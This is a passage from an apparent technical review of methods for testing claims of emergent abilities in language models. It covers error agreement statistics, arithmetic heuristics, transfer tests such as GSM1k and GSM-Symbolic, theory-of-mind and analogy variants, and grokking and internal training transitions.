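Two models agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two models with 80% accuracy, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 90% of items, Cohen's κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. On 100 items, each model fails 20, and 15 of those are items both models fail.

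Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate κ to the probability that one model copies the other's responses. When the two models are equally accurate, as here, a κ of 0.69 is what we would expect if the second model copied the first on 69% of items and answered the rest independently. They also warn that measured values are noisy, and calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. For κ = 0.69, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.87 with 100 items and 0.63 to 0.74 with 1,000.

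A study of emergence would compare the two models just before and after the jump in performance. Suppose the smaller model solves 60 of 100 items and the larger one solves 80. The larger model's 20 failures could all be among the smaller model's 40, or some or all of them could be items the smaller model solved.

| Failed by both models | Failed only by the larger model | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
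| 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 14 | 6 | 68% | 0.27 |
| 8 | 12 | 56% | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 40% | −0.36 |

In the first row, the larger model fixes half of the smaller one's failures and adds none. This pattern gives the highest κ possible with these accuracies, so the tester should compare the measured κ with 0.55 rather than 1. In the last row, the larger model solves everything the smaller one failed but fails 20 items the smaller one solved, which would be a good reason to suspect a new method.

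New failures can also arise by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between Pythia models of the same size, trained with different seeds, was only about 0.5 on a similar scale. Before attributing a low κ to size, the tester should compare two training runs of the smaller model.

A high κ is also ambiguous, because it can reflect differences in item difficulty as well as a shared method. Suppose two models use unrelated methods, and each solves every item in the easy half of a test and 60% of the items in the hard half. Each scores 80%, they agree on 76% of items, and κ is 0.25, although their errors within the hard half are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases, and examines question difficulty as a possible confound. Calculating κ separately for items of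 similar difficulty reduces the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues say that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They compared image-recognition networks with people. Two networks with different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had a κ of 0.79 on line drawings. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people had a κ of 0.33 with each other, but only about 0.07 with a standard network. A network designed to resemble the brain also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with the standard network.

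The statistic κ ignores what the wrong answers were. If one model answers 34 × 29 with 1006 and another answers 63, because it added the numbers instead of multiplying them, κ counts the two errors as agreement. Testers therefore need to examine the wrong answers as well.

### Structured errors from a collection of heuristics

Regular mistakes don't prove that a model is following an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and found that they solved short arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons (small computing units in the network) responded to simple patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction problem was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more probable. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a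 certain range. Each neuron contributed only a little, but together they usually made the right answer the most probable.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most influential neurons to recognizable heuristics. To check that these neurons mattered, they switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems where the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several heuristics contribute to every answer.

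They then compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed. On average, more heuristics applied to the failed problems, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower. A model of this kind could easily make structured errors. For 34 × 29, suppose the heuristics favor numbers between 900 and 1,080 that end in 6. The correct answer is 986, and every wrong answer that fits differs from it by a multiple of 10 no greater than 90, so all would count as structured under Sato's definition.

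The heuristics also developed gradually. In Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, Nikankin and colleagues found them at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, and more of the final set appeared as training continued. The researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method. A model's errors could therefore become rarer and more regular while its basic method stayed the same.

These results may not apply to every model. Llama 3 treats numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. Qwen models process each digit separately, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that such models might work differently. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small network that does represent the carry. It learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 89% accuracy when spaces separated the digits, but with only 1% accuracy without them. Its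 remaining errors were almost always off by one, but Satariyan and colleagues could not tell from them whether the carry was slightly wrong or the network had confused neighboring digits.

Heuristics can also account for much of what language models do outside arithmetic. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that just three properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters gave to words in ordinary sentences. The properties were how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. An uncommon skill could still depend on something else, but a tester who wants to rule out heuristics should first measure how well such simple predictors do on the test.

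### Fewer and harder errors

As accuracy rises, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from harder problems, which can change the mix of error types even if the model's method stays the same. Suppose 50% of errors on easy problems and 90% of errors on hard ones are structured, whatever the model's size. A small model makes 1,000 errors of each kind, so 70% of its errors are structured. A larger model makes 10 errors on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, so 86% of its errors are structured. To avoid mistaking this shift for a change in method, the tester can compare errors on problems that both models failed, or within groups of equally difficult problems.

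In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. GPT-4o described the errors, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 39 categories. Misunderstanding the problem's requirements accounted for 13.56% of errors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 8.58% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Incomplete analysis of boundary conditions (special cases at the limits of a problem) rose from none of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors to 2.33% of GPT-4o's. Sun and colleagues describe this as a shift toward more sophisticated reasoning failures. But a model that misreads a problem may never reach the step where it could overlook a boundary condition, so a new type of error can appear because the model completes more of the earlier steps. The categories also depend on how GPT-4o described each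 mistake.

A very accurate model may make almost no errors to classify. In Sato's experiment, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made only 14 unstructured errors, and GPT-5.2 made no errors on the 15,876 problems with both numbers up to 126. A model would make more errors on longer numbers, but it might not use the same method for them as for short ones.

A model can be competent without making the mistakes a person would make. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes similar errors and uncertainty. They note that copying human errors may be counterproductive on tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems. A pocket calculator follows an algorithm and always carries digits correctly, but it fails when a number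 is too long for its display. A larger model whose mistakes don't resemble those of a student doing long multiplication may still have learned a general procedure, and the tester would need to work out where that procedure fails.

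## Transfer: whether the ability holds on items unlike those tested

A tester can find out where a model's method fails by using a transfer test, whose items need the same skill as the original ones but differ in a stated respect. For example, asking for 47 × 83 after 34 × 29 can help distinguish someone who has learned long multiplication from someone who has memorized a list of products and can do only those on the list.

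### Five distances from the original test

The table below starts from this problem: "Ann buys 3 pens at $2 each and pays with a $10 bill. How much change does she get?"

| Change | Example | Explanation that success excludes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh item of the same kind | A new problem about a baker and her eggs | The model saw this item in training | It memorized templates for common problems |
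| New names or numbers | Raj buys 4 pens at $3 each and pays with a $20 bill | The model recalls the answer "$4" | It puts new numbers into a memorized template |
| New wording or layout | The $10 bill comes first, and the pens are blue | The model relies on the order of the numbers | Its method works only on short problems |
| Longer or harder item | Ann buys five kinds of goods and gets a discount | The template has a fixed number of steps | Its method works only on shopping problems |
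| Different task, same skill | Find the mistake in a cashier's bill | The method works on only one task | The model learned the two tasks separately |

The order is approximate. Changing only Ann's name alters the problem less than writing a new one does, and a model that had memorized the answer could still give it. A model could also pass *GSM-SEM* (2026) by recognizing the original problems and recalling their answers, because *GSM-SEM* generates variants of math problems but keeps the final answer fixed so that testers don't have to work out new ones.

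Some changes fall between two rows. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition that uses olympiad problems, includes variants that move the same mathematical structure to a different subject. Success on these variants rules out more alternative explanations than success on reworded problems does, but the task is still to solve a math problem.

### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is a model's score on the original items minus its score on the variants. To test a claim of emergence, the tester measures the gap at every model size and checks how it changes where the original score jumps. Here are three invented results for one family of models.

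| Parameters | Original items | Variants, shared jump | Variants, narrow jump | Variants, delayed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 16 billion | 70% | 66% | 9% | 20% |
| 64 billion | 85% | 82% | 12% | 80% |

The two smallest models fail on everything, so their gap is close to zero in every case. If scores on the variants jump along with scores on the original items, the larger models have gained something that applies to both. If only the original score jumps, the gain is specific to those items. Leaked questions could cause this even if every model trained on them, because larger models may memorize more. In the delayed case, a narrow ability appears at 16 billion parameters and a broader one by 64 billion, so the skill becomes general at a larger model size than the one at which the original score jumps.

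A single run per model size may not be enough to tell these cases apart, because success on longer problems in the addition and counting experiments depended heavily on the random seed.

### When the variants are harder

Harder variants lower the score even of a model that has the skill. For example, if the original problems take four steps and the variants take six, a model with the same independent chance of error at every step will score lower on the variants.

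| Chance of getting a step right | Original, 4 steps | Variant, 6 steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 5% | 8 points |
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 15 points |
| 96% | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| 99% | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

The gap widens and then closes even though the method never changes, so a closing gap in larger models does not by itself show that they have acquired a more general method. The tester has to compare the variant score with the score expected from the extra difficulty alone, which in this example is the original score raised to the power 6/4.

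It is better to avoid the problem by matching the two sets for number of steps and size of numbers, then checking that they are equally hard for people, or for models too old to have seen either set. If one set is still harder, the tester can include the difference in the statistical analysis.

### Fresh problems: GSM1k

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, so later models may have been trained on its questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) describes a private replacement called GSM1k. Scale AI, a data company, paid people to write its 1,205 new problems without help from language models.

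The researchers matched the new problems in GSM1k to those in GSM8K by estimated number of steps and size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on older data also did about equally well on both sets, but one, GPT-2, scored below 1%, which is too low to reveal a difference.

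The largest gap was 8 points, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat. The table shows results for two generations of Meta's Llama models. The second prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 23.6% | 24.6% | −1.1 | 0.5 |
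| Llama 2, 70 billion | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The score rose by 41 points on the old problems and 43 on the new ones from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, so leaked questions cannot explain the rise. For all three Llama 2 models, the gap between the old and new problems is small enough to be chance.

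The gap is smaller for the larger Llama 3 model (1.4 percentage points, against 6.2 for the smaller one), but the two models differ less in how much their error rates rose relative to where they started. On the new problems, the share of wrong answers rose by a quarter for the smaller model (from 24.8 to 31.0%) and by a sixth for the larger one (from 8.6 to 10.0%). With the second prompt, the smaller model's gap could also be due to chance.

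The choice of prompt can even hide a gap between scores on GSM8K and on the new problems in GSM1k. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter math model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, apparently because of a formatting problem. With the second prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, so its score on the new problems went from 3 points higher to 6 points lower. Testers therefore have to check that the prompt lets the model use the ability before they measure transfer.

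A gap does not prove that the test questions leaked. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was modest and had clear exceptions. Zhang and colleagues point to a math model that had one of the largest gaps but gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on data resembling GSM8K, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K. Conversely, the Llemma models showed hardly any gap, although their developers found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

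The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Either their developers kept the test questions out of the training data, or the models saw those questions but still learned to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting and they doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. Their table weakens this argument, since one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of only 0.9 points between the two sets with the standard prompt.

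### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

A model that solves fresh problems may still rely on templates. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) examined this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They took these results as evidence that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

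They also emphasized how much scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems. For Gemma2-9B, a Google model, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. That spread is not surprising by itself, because a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would typically show a spread of about 18 points over 50 such sets.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 20 of the open models. Because versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, it used a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have had a gap, because 100 original problems give an imprecise baseline that could easily hide a drop of a few points.

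The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. Długosz and colleagues calculated each problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a problem containing 44, 58 and 5 has a load of 1.64 + 1.76 + 0.70 = 4.1. Adjusting for this load made the gap insignificant in four of the eight models.

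The researchers then changed the prompt to see why the eight models did worse. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer had a significant gap when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when its worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to which object. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. They inferred these causes from behavior alone, and all the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

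### Longer problems and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer. In one example, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the total $24. The longest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18. Scores fell at an increasing rate as the problems got longer, which they considered consistent with pattern matching.

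If every step were equally hard, each added step would remove the same share of the remaining score, so the loss in points would shrink with each step. Adding equally hard steps therefore can't explain losses that grow, but the added steps may be harder. The discount requires the model to check a condition and calculate a percentage, whereas the earlier steps require only multiplication and addition.

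The largest drops came from adding a fact that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such facts lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by more than 65%.

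When irrelevant facts lower a model's score, the cause could be a failure of reasoning or a reasonable guess about what the question wants. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 test meant to separate the two. Apple had not released the original problems with irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 added facts truly irrelevant. Across the full set, models showed drops like those in the original paper. On the problems whose added facts were judged irrelevant, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically significant.

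With 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of a few points but not a drop of 30 points. A bigger weakness is that GPT-5.5 may have been most likely to exclude the sentences that mislead language models. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the facts instead of 12% and again left no significant drop, but the two audits agreed only weakly. Human auditors would provide a better check.

Other recent tests also find smaller gaps in leading models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied changes of increasing strength to the same 100 problems. Distracting context caused only one model, GPT-4o-mini, to collapse. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% across 13 changes to the text of math problems. All the models did fairly well with changed words, but open-weight models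 did much worse when the changes distorted the order or appearance of the text, and some scored zero.

Like the comparisons of cyber agents, these don't isolate the effect of scale. The original experiment can't show that effect either. The blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations* points out that all but one of the experiment's open models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### The same sums in a different layout

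Small networks let researchers control the training data exactly. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written in the form 49+07=056. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The basic model got 92% of these sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056, the model got 0.08% right.

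Performance collapsed because the model identified digits by their position in the text, and the added zeros moved them to new positions. Harder arithmetic cannot explain the collapse, since the numbers and carries were the same. The model had also seen every digit rule in training, which covered all 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry.

Training on both layouts fixed much of this failure, raising accuracy on the new layout to 44%, although accuracy on the original one fell to 59%. But the model still scored zero on real three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds column, such as 241 + 320, so its success with the new layout did not extend to larger numbers.

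A likely reason is that the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1, and was 1 only when there was a carry from the tens. Shintani's measurements suggest that the network treated this digit as a sign of a carry rather than as a count of hundreds. In a related model, extra examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy on the three kinds of three-digit sum to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Adding the same amount of repeated training data made almost no difference.

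The model now often got the upper digits right but the lower ones wrong. Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, and to 72–75% in a somewhat larger network. Each repair added examples chosen to correct a particular failure, so the gains show what the network could learn, not that it already had the skill.

Holding back a random fifth of the data, as is common, would not have revealed any of this. Shintani found that a simple procedure can solve every held-back two-digit sum using digit rules collected from the other four fifths. Such a test can rule out memorized answers but cannot detect dependence on the layout. The experiment does not show that large language models have the same weakness, and it did not test whether the gap closes with size.

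### Altered stories and theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In a standard test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child being tested has to say where the character will look. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) describes the claimed level as comparable to that of nine-year-olds.

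Kosinski's 2024 version was more modest. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Because the stories were new, the model is unlikely to have memorized them, but it could have learned that the character in this type of story is usually wrong.

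Ullman tested this kind of explanation by removing the false belief. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. In the altered story, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. A model that passes the original test by always following the label will fail the altered one. Ullman reported many cases in which GPT-3.5 did this, and concluded that its success on the original was probably not theory of mind.

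A tester could measure this across model sizes by giving credit only when a model answers both stories correctly. A model that follows the label scores zero on these pairs, while one that chooses at random between popcorn and chocolate scores 25%. However, this all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, replied that the failures could have several causes. They changed the story a little at a time to test each one. For example, a model might track beliefs but fail to infer that a character looking at a transparent bag can see inside it. Adding a sentence saying she sees the popcorn would remove that obstacle. If the model still answered "chocolate", a better explanation would be that it relied on the label. Pi and colleagues concluded that language models go beyond simple pattern matching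 but lack a robust, humanlike theory of mind.

These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't cover current models. To support a claim of emergence, researchers would also need to show how scores on the altered stories changed with model size.

### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu claimed that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in large language models. Some of their evidence came from letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.

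Critics changed the alphabet because the ordinary one is so common in training data. If a made-up alphabet begins x, l, w, g, m, the same rule turns "x l w g" into "x l w m". *Response* (2023) used an invented alphabet and a rule that moves two letters ahead instead of one. It argued that if GPT-3 can really reason by analogy, its performance should not depend on the alphabet. It used human results to check that the new problems were fair.

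Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with several GPT models and found that the models' accuracy fell more than people's did on altered alphabets. They also asked each model for the letter before or after a given one in these alphabets. The models usually answered correctly, which suggests they could interpret the altered alphabets.

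This check only partly solves the problem of difficulty. A puzzle may require several lookups in the new alphabet, and a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get six in a row right only 74% of the time. A better control would require the same number of lookups without any analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that critics had misunderstood some of the original materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve the new variants. Success would count against the idea that models can only repeat familiar letter sequences, but to find out when the ability appeared, researchers would have to compare results on ordinary and altered alphabets at each model size.

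### What failure on a variant proves

Failure on a variant shows that the model's method, as the tester elicited it, does not cover that variant, but the original success may still reflect a real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still solved half of the new problems, which it could not have memorized. Shintani's first model had a real but narrow ability to add two-digit numbers in one layout.

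People's skills can be narrow too. Many children who can add 8 and 4 write 12 in the blank in 8 + 4 = __ + 5, because they read the equals sign as an instruction to write the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the performance of a student with genuine mathematical understanding would vary less than the models' did when only the names changed. Testing this claim requires giving students the same problems.

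For safety testing, even a narrow ability may matter. If a model can carry out a dangerous procedure only when the request has a standard form, a user can phrase the request that way. A failure on reworded requests would show that the skill is limited but not that the model is safe.

### How much transfer "understanding" requires

Researchers in these disputes set different standards, partly because they use different words. Zhang and colleagues say that models that solve new grade-school problems can reason, even if they do somewhat better on the published ones. By that standard, a jump on GSM8K must come with a jump on GSM1k.

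*Response* requires performance to stay about the same when the alphabet changes. Ullman similarly treats failures after trivial changes as a reason to doubt that a model has theory of mind at all. Pi and colleagues allow for an ability that goes beyond matching patterns but is less robust than a person's. Krakauer and colleagues would also want evidence of internal representations, which transfer results cannot provide directly.

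Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. Repeating a known solution therefore doesn't count, but whether a goal is new depends on the training data. Shintani could list every sum in his models' training data. For most leading language models, only the developers can search that data, so outside testers have to infer whether an item is new from how they made it.

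## Evidence from inside the model

Error patterns and transfer tests can distinguish two methods only if the methods give different answers to some question. If a task has just 12,769 possible questions, for example, a network that has memorized every answer will behave identically on any test to one that calculates them. On larger tasks the two methods may differ on some questions, but a tester has to think of one of those questions.

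A researcher with access to the network's weights can look for a component that carries out the method, such as an attention head or a pattern in the weights. She can measure how the component grows during training or across model sizes, and remove it to see whether the ability disappears. The removal test is needed because a network can contain a component that it doesn't use.

### What a network learns when it groks

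In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial datasets built from simple rules. Some networks fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect scores on the new ones much later in training. They called this delayed success grokking. Smaller datasets required more training before it happened.

The best-understood case is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer to 60 + 70 is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these questions and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs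 (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%.

By examining the finished network's weights, they worked out how it adds:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is called the frequency, and the network stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
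3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough in practice. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 gives a value of 1 to the correct answer, 17, and 0.998 to a wrong answer, 25. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets 1.4.

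Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70%. The network therefore depends on these frequencies, and the account covers nearly everything it does on this task.

### Progress before the jump

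Nanda and colleagues then applied two progress measures to earlier checkpoints to track the growth of the final method. Restricted loss is the network's loss using only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit for adding on the circle improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those frequencies. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has memorized the examples, but one that relies on the circuit will do badly.

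| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was changing its method while its loss on both training and test questions stayed flat. It still relied partly on memorization, which doesn't help with new questions. The jump came when weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorized solution. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because the test loss is continuous and fell suddenly too.

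The delay depended on how Nanda and colleagues trained the network. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the artificial datasets where it was first seen. They attribute grokking to a difference in how training and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network with very large weights can therefore fit its training examples long before it can handle new ones.

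Researchers cannot yet use progress measures of this kind for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had analyzed the finished network. They also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones matter, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

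### Grammar in a masked language model

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found that the internal change was itself abrupt in BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words. In "The dog chased a black cat", one head might link "black" to "cat" and another might link "cat" to "chased". Chen and colleagues measured this structure by comparing the heads' links with the grammatical links in 1,000 newspaper documents.

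The share of correct links jumped between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, as loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to rise sharply on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one. All three training runs showed this order, and the transitions still appeared when measured with continuous metrics.

To date each transition, Chen and colleagues looked for the time t at which a measure f accelerated most:

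[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score is 20 at step 15,000, 21 at step 20,000 and 45 at step 25,000, the formula's value at step 20,000 is (45 − 21) − (21 − 20) = 23. The formula has a largest value on every curve, even a smooth one, so it can locate a break but cannot prove that there is one. The evidence that a change was abrupt has to come from the curves.

The order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but both could result from something else. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it when they reversed the term's sign. The table shows results averaged over three runs of each version after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

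| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

Suppressing the structure prevented the sharp rise on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The table supports a weaker claim, because the suppressed models still scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%. Suppression also hurt GLUE and the overall loss, so part of the damage may come from making it harder for the model to use informative words. Promoting the structure left the BLiMP score unchanged.

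The length of the suppression also mattered. When it lasted only 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner afterwards and the loss was slightly lower, although this advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, attention structure never spiked. By then the models had learned another strategy, which began to lower their loss at about 6,000 steps. Early training can therefore determine which strategy a model ends up with.

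Chen and colleagues changed the training because removing a component from a finished network is weaker evidence than it seems. A component can lose its function during training but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes damage, which they compare to the human tailbone. Removal also tests only whether the finished network needs the component, not whether the network needed it to learn the skill.

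### Transitions that the average hides

BERT's transition was large enough to see in the overall loss. Most are not, but measuring a single skill can reveal them. The review by Barez and colleagues gives the example of in-context learning, which researchers have measured by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. This isolates the benefit of having more text to draw on. The score changes abruptly while the model is forming induction heads, which help it continue repeated patterns, but the overall loss shows only a small bump.

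This requires knowing which skill to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, which searches for skills without researchers having to name them in advance. It tracks the loss on each example instead of the average loss, then divides the changes in each example's loss according to how the model's parameters moved.

A model's parameters can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Each training step moves the point. For a small move, the change in an example's loss due to movement in one direction is approximately

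(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

POLCA adds a correction for curvature and sums the changes over time to produce a separate loss curve for each direction. Suppose an example's loss falls by 0.1 in each of two periods. Movement in one direction may have caused all of the first fall and movement in another all of the second, even though the total fell steadily. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions where the loss curved most sharply, then grouped examples whose loss curves changed at similar times.

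They tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the units, tens, hundreds and thousands, but not the digits that required a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of digits required one, roughly what random sorting would give, because a carry enters the tens or hundreds column about half the time. POLCA's best group had 97%. This advantage is partly due to POLCA making a new set of groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure one. But a group with 90% carries appeared in the second direction they examined, which would be unlikely by luck.

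About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had leveled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This count uses the BERT study's acceleration formula, so it may include some curves that bend only mildly.

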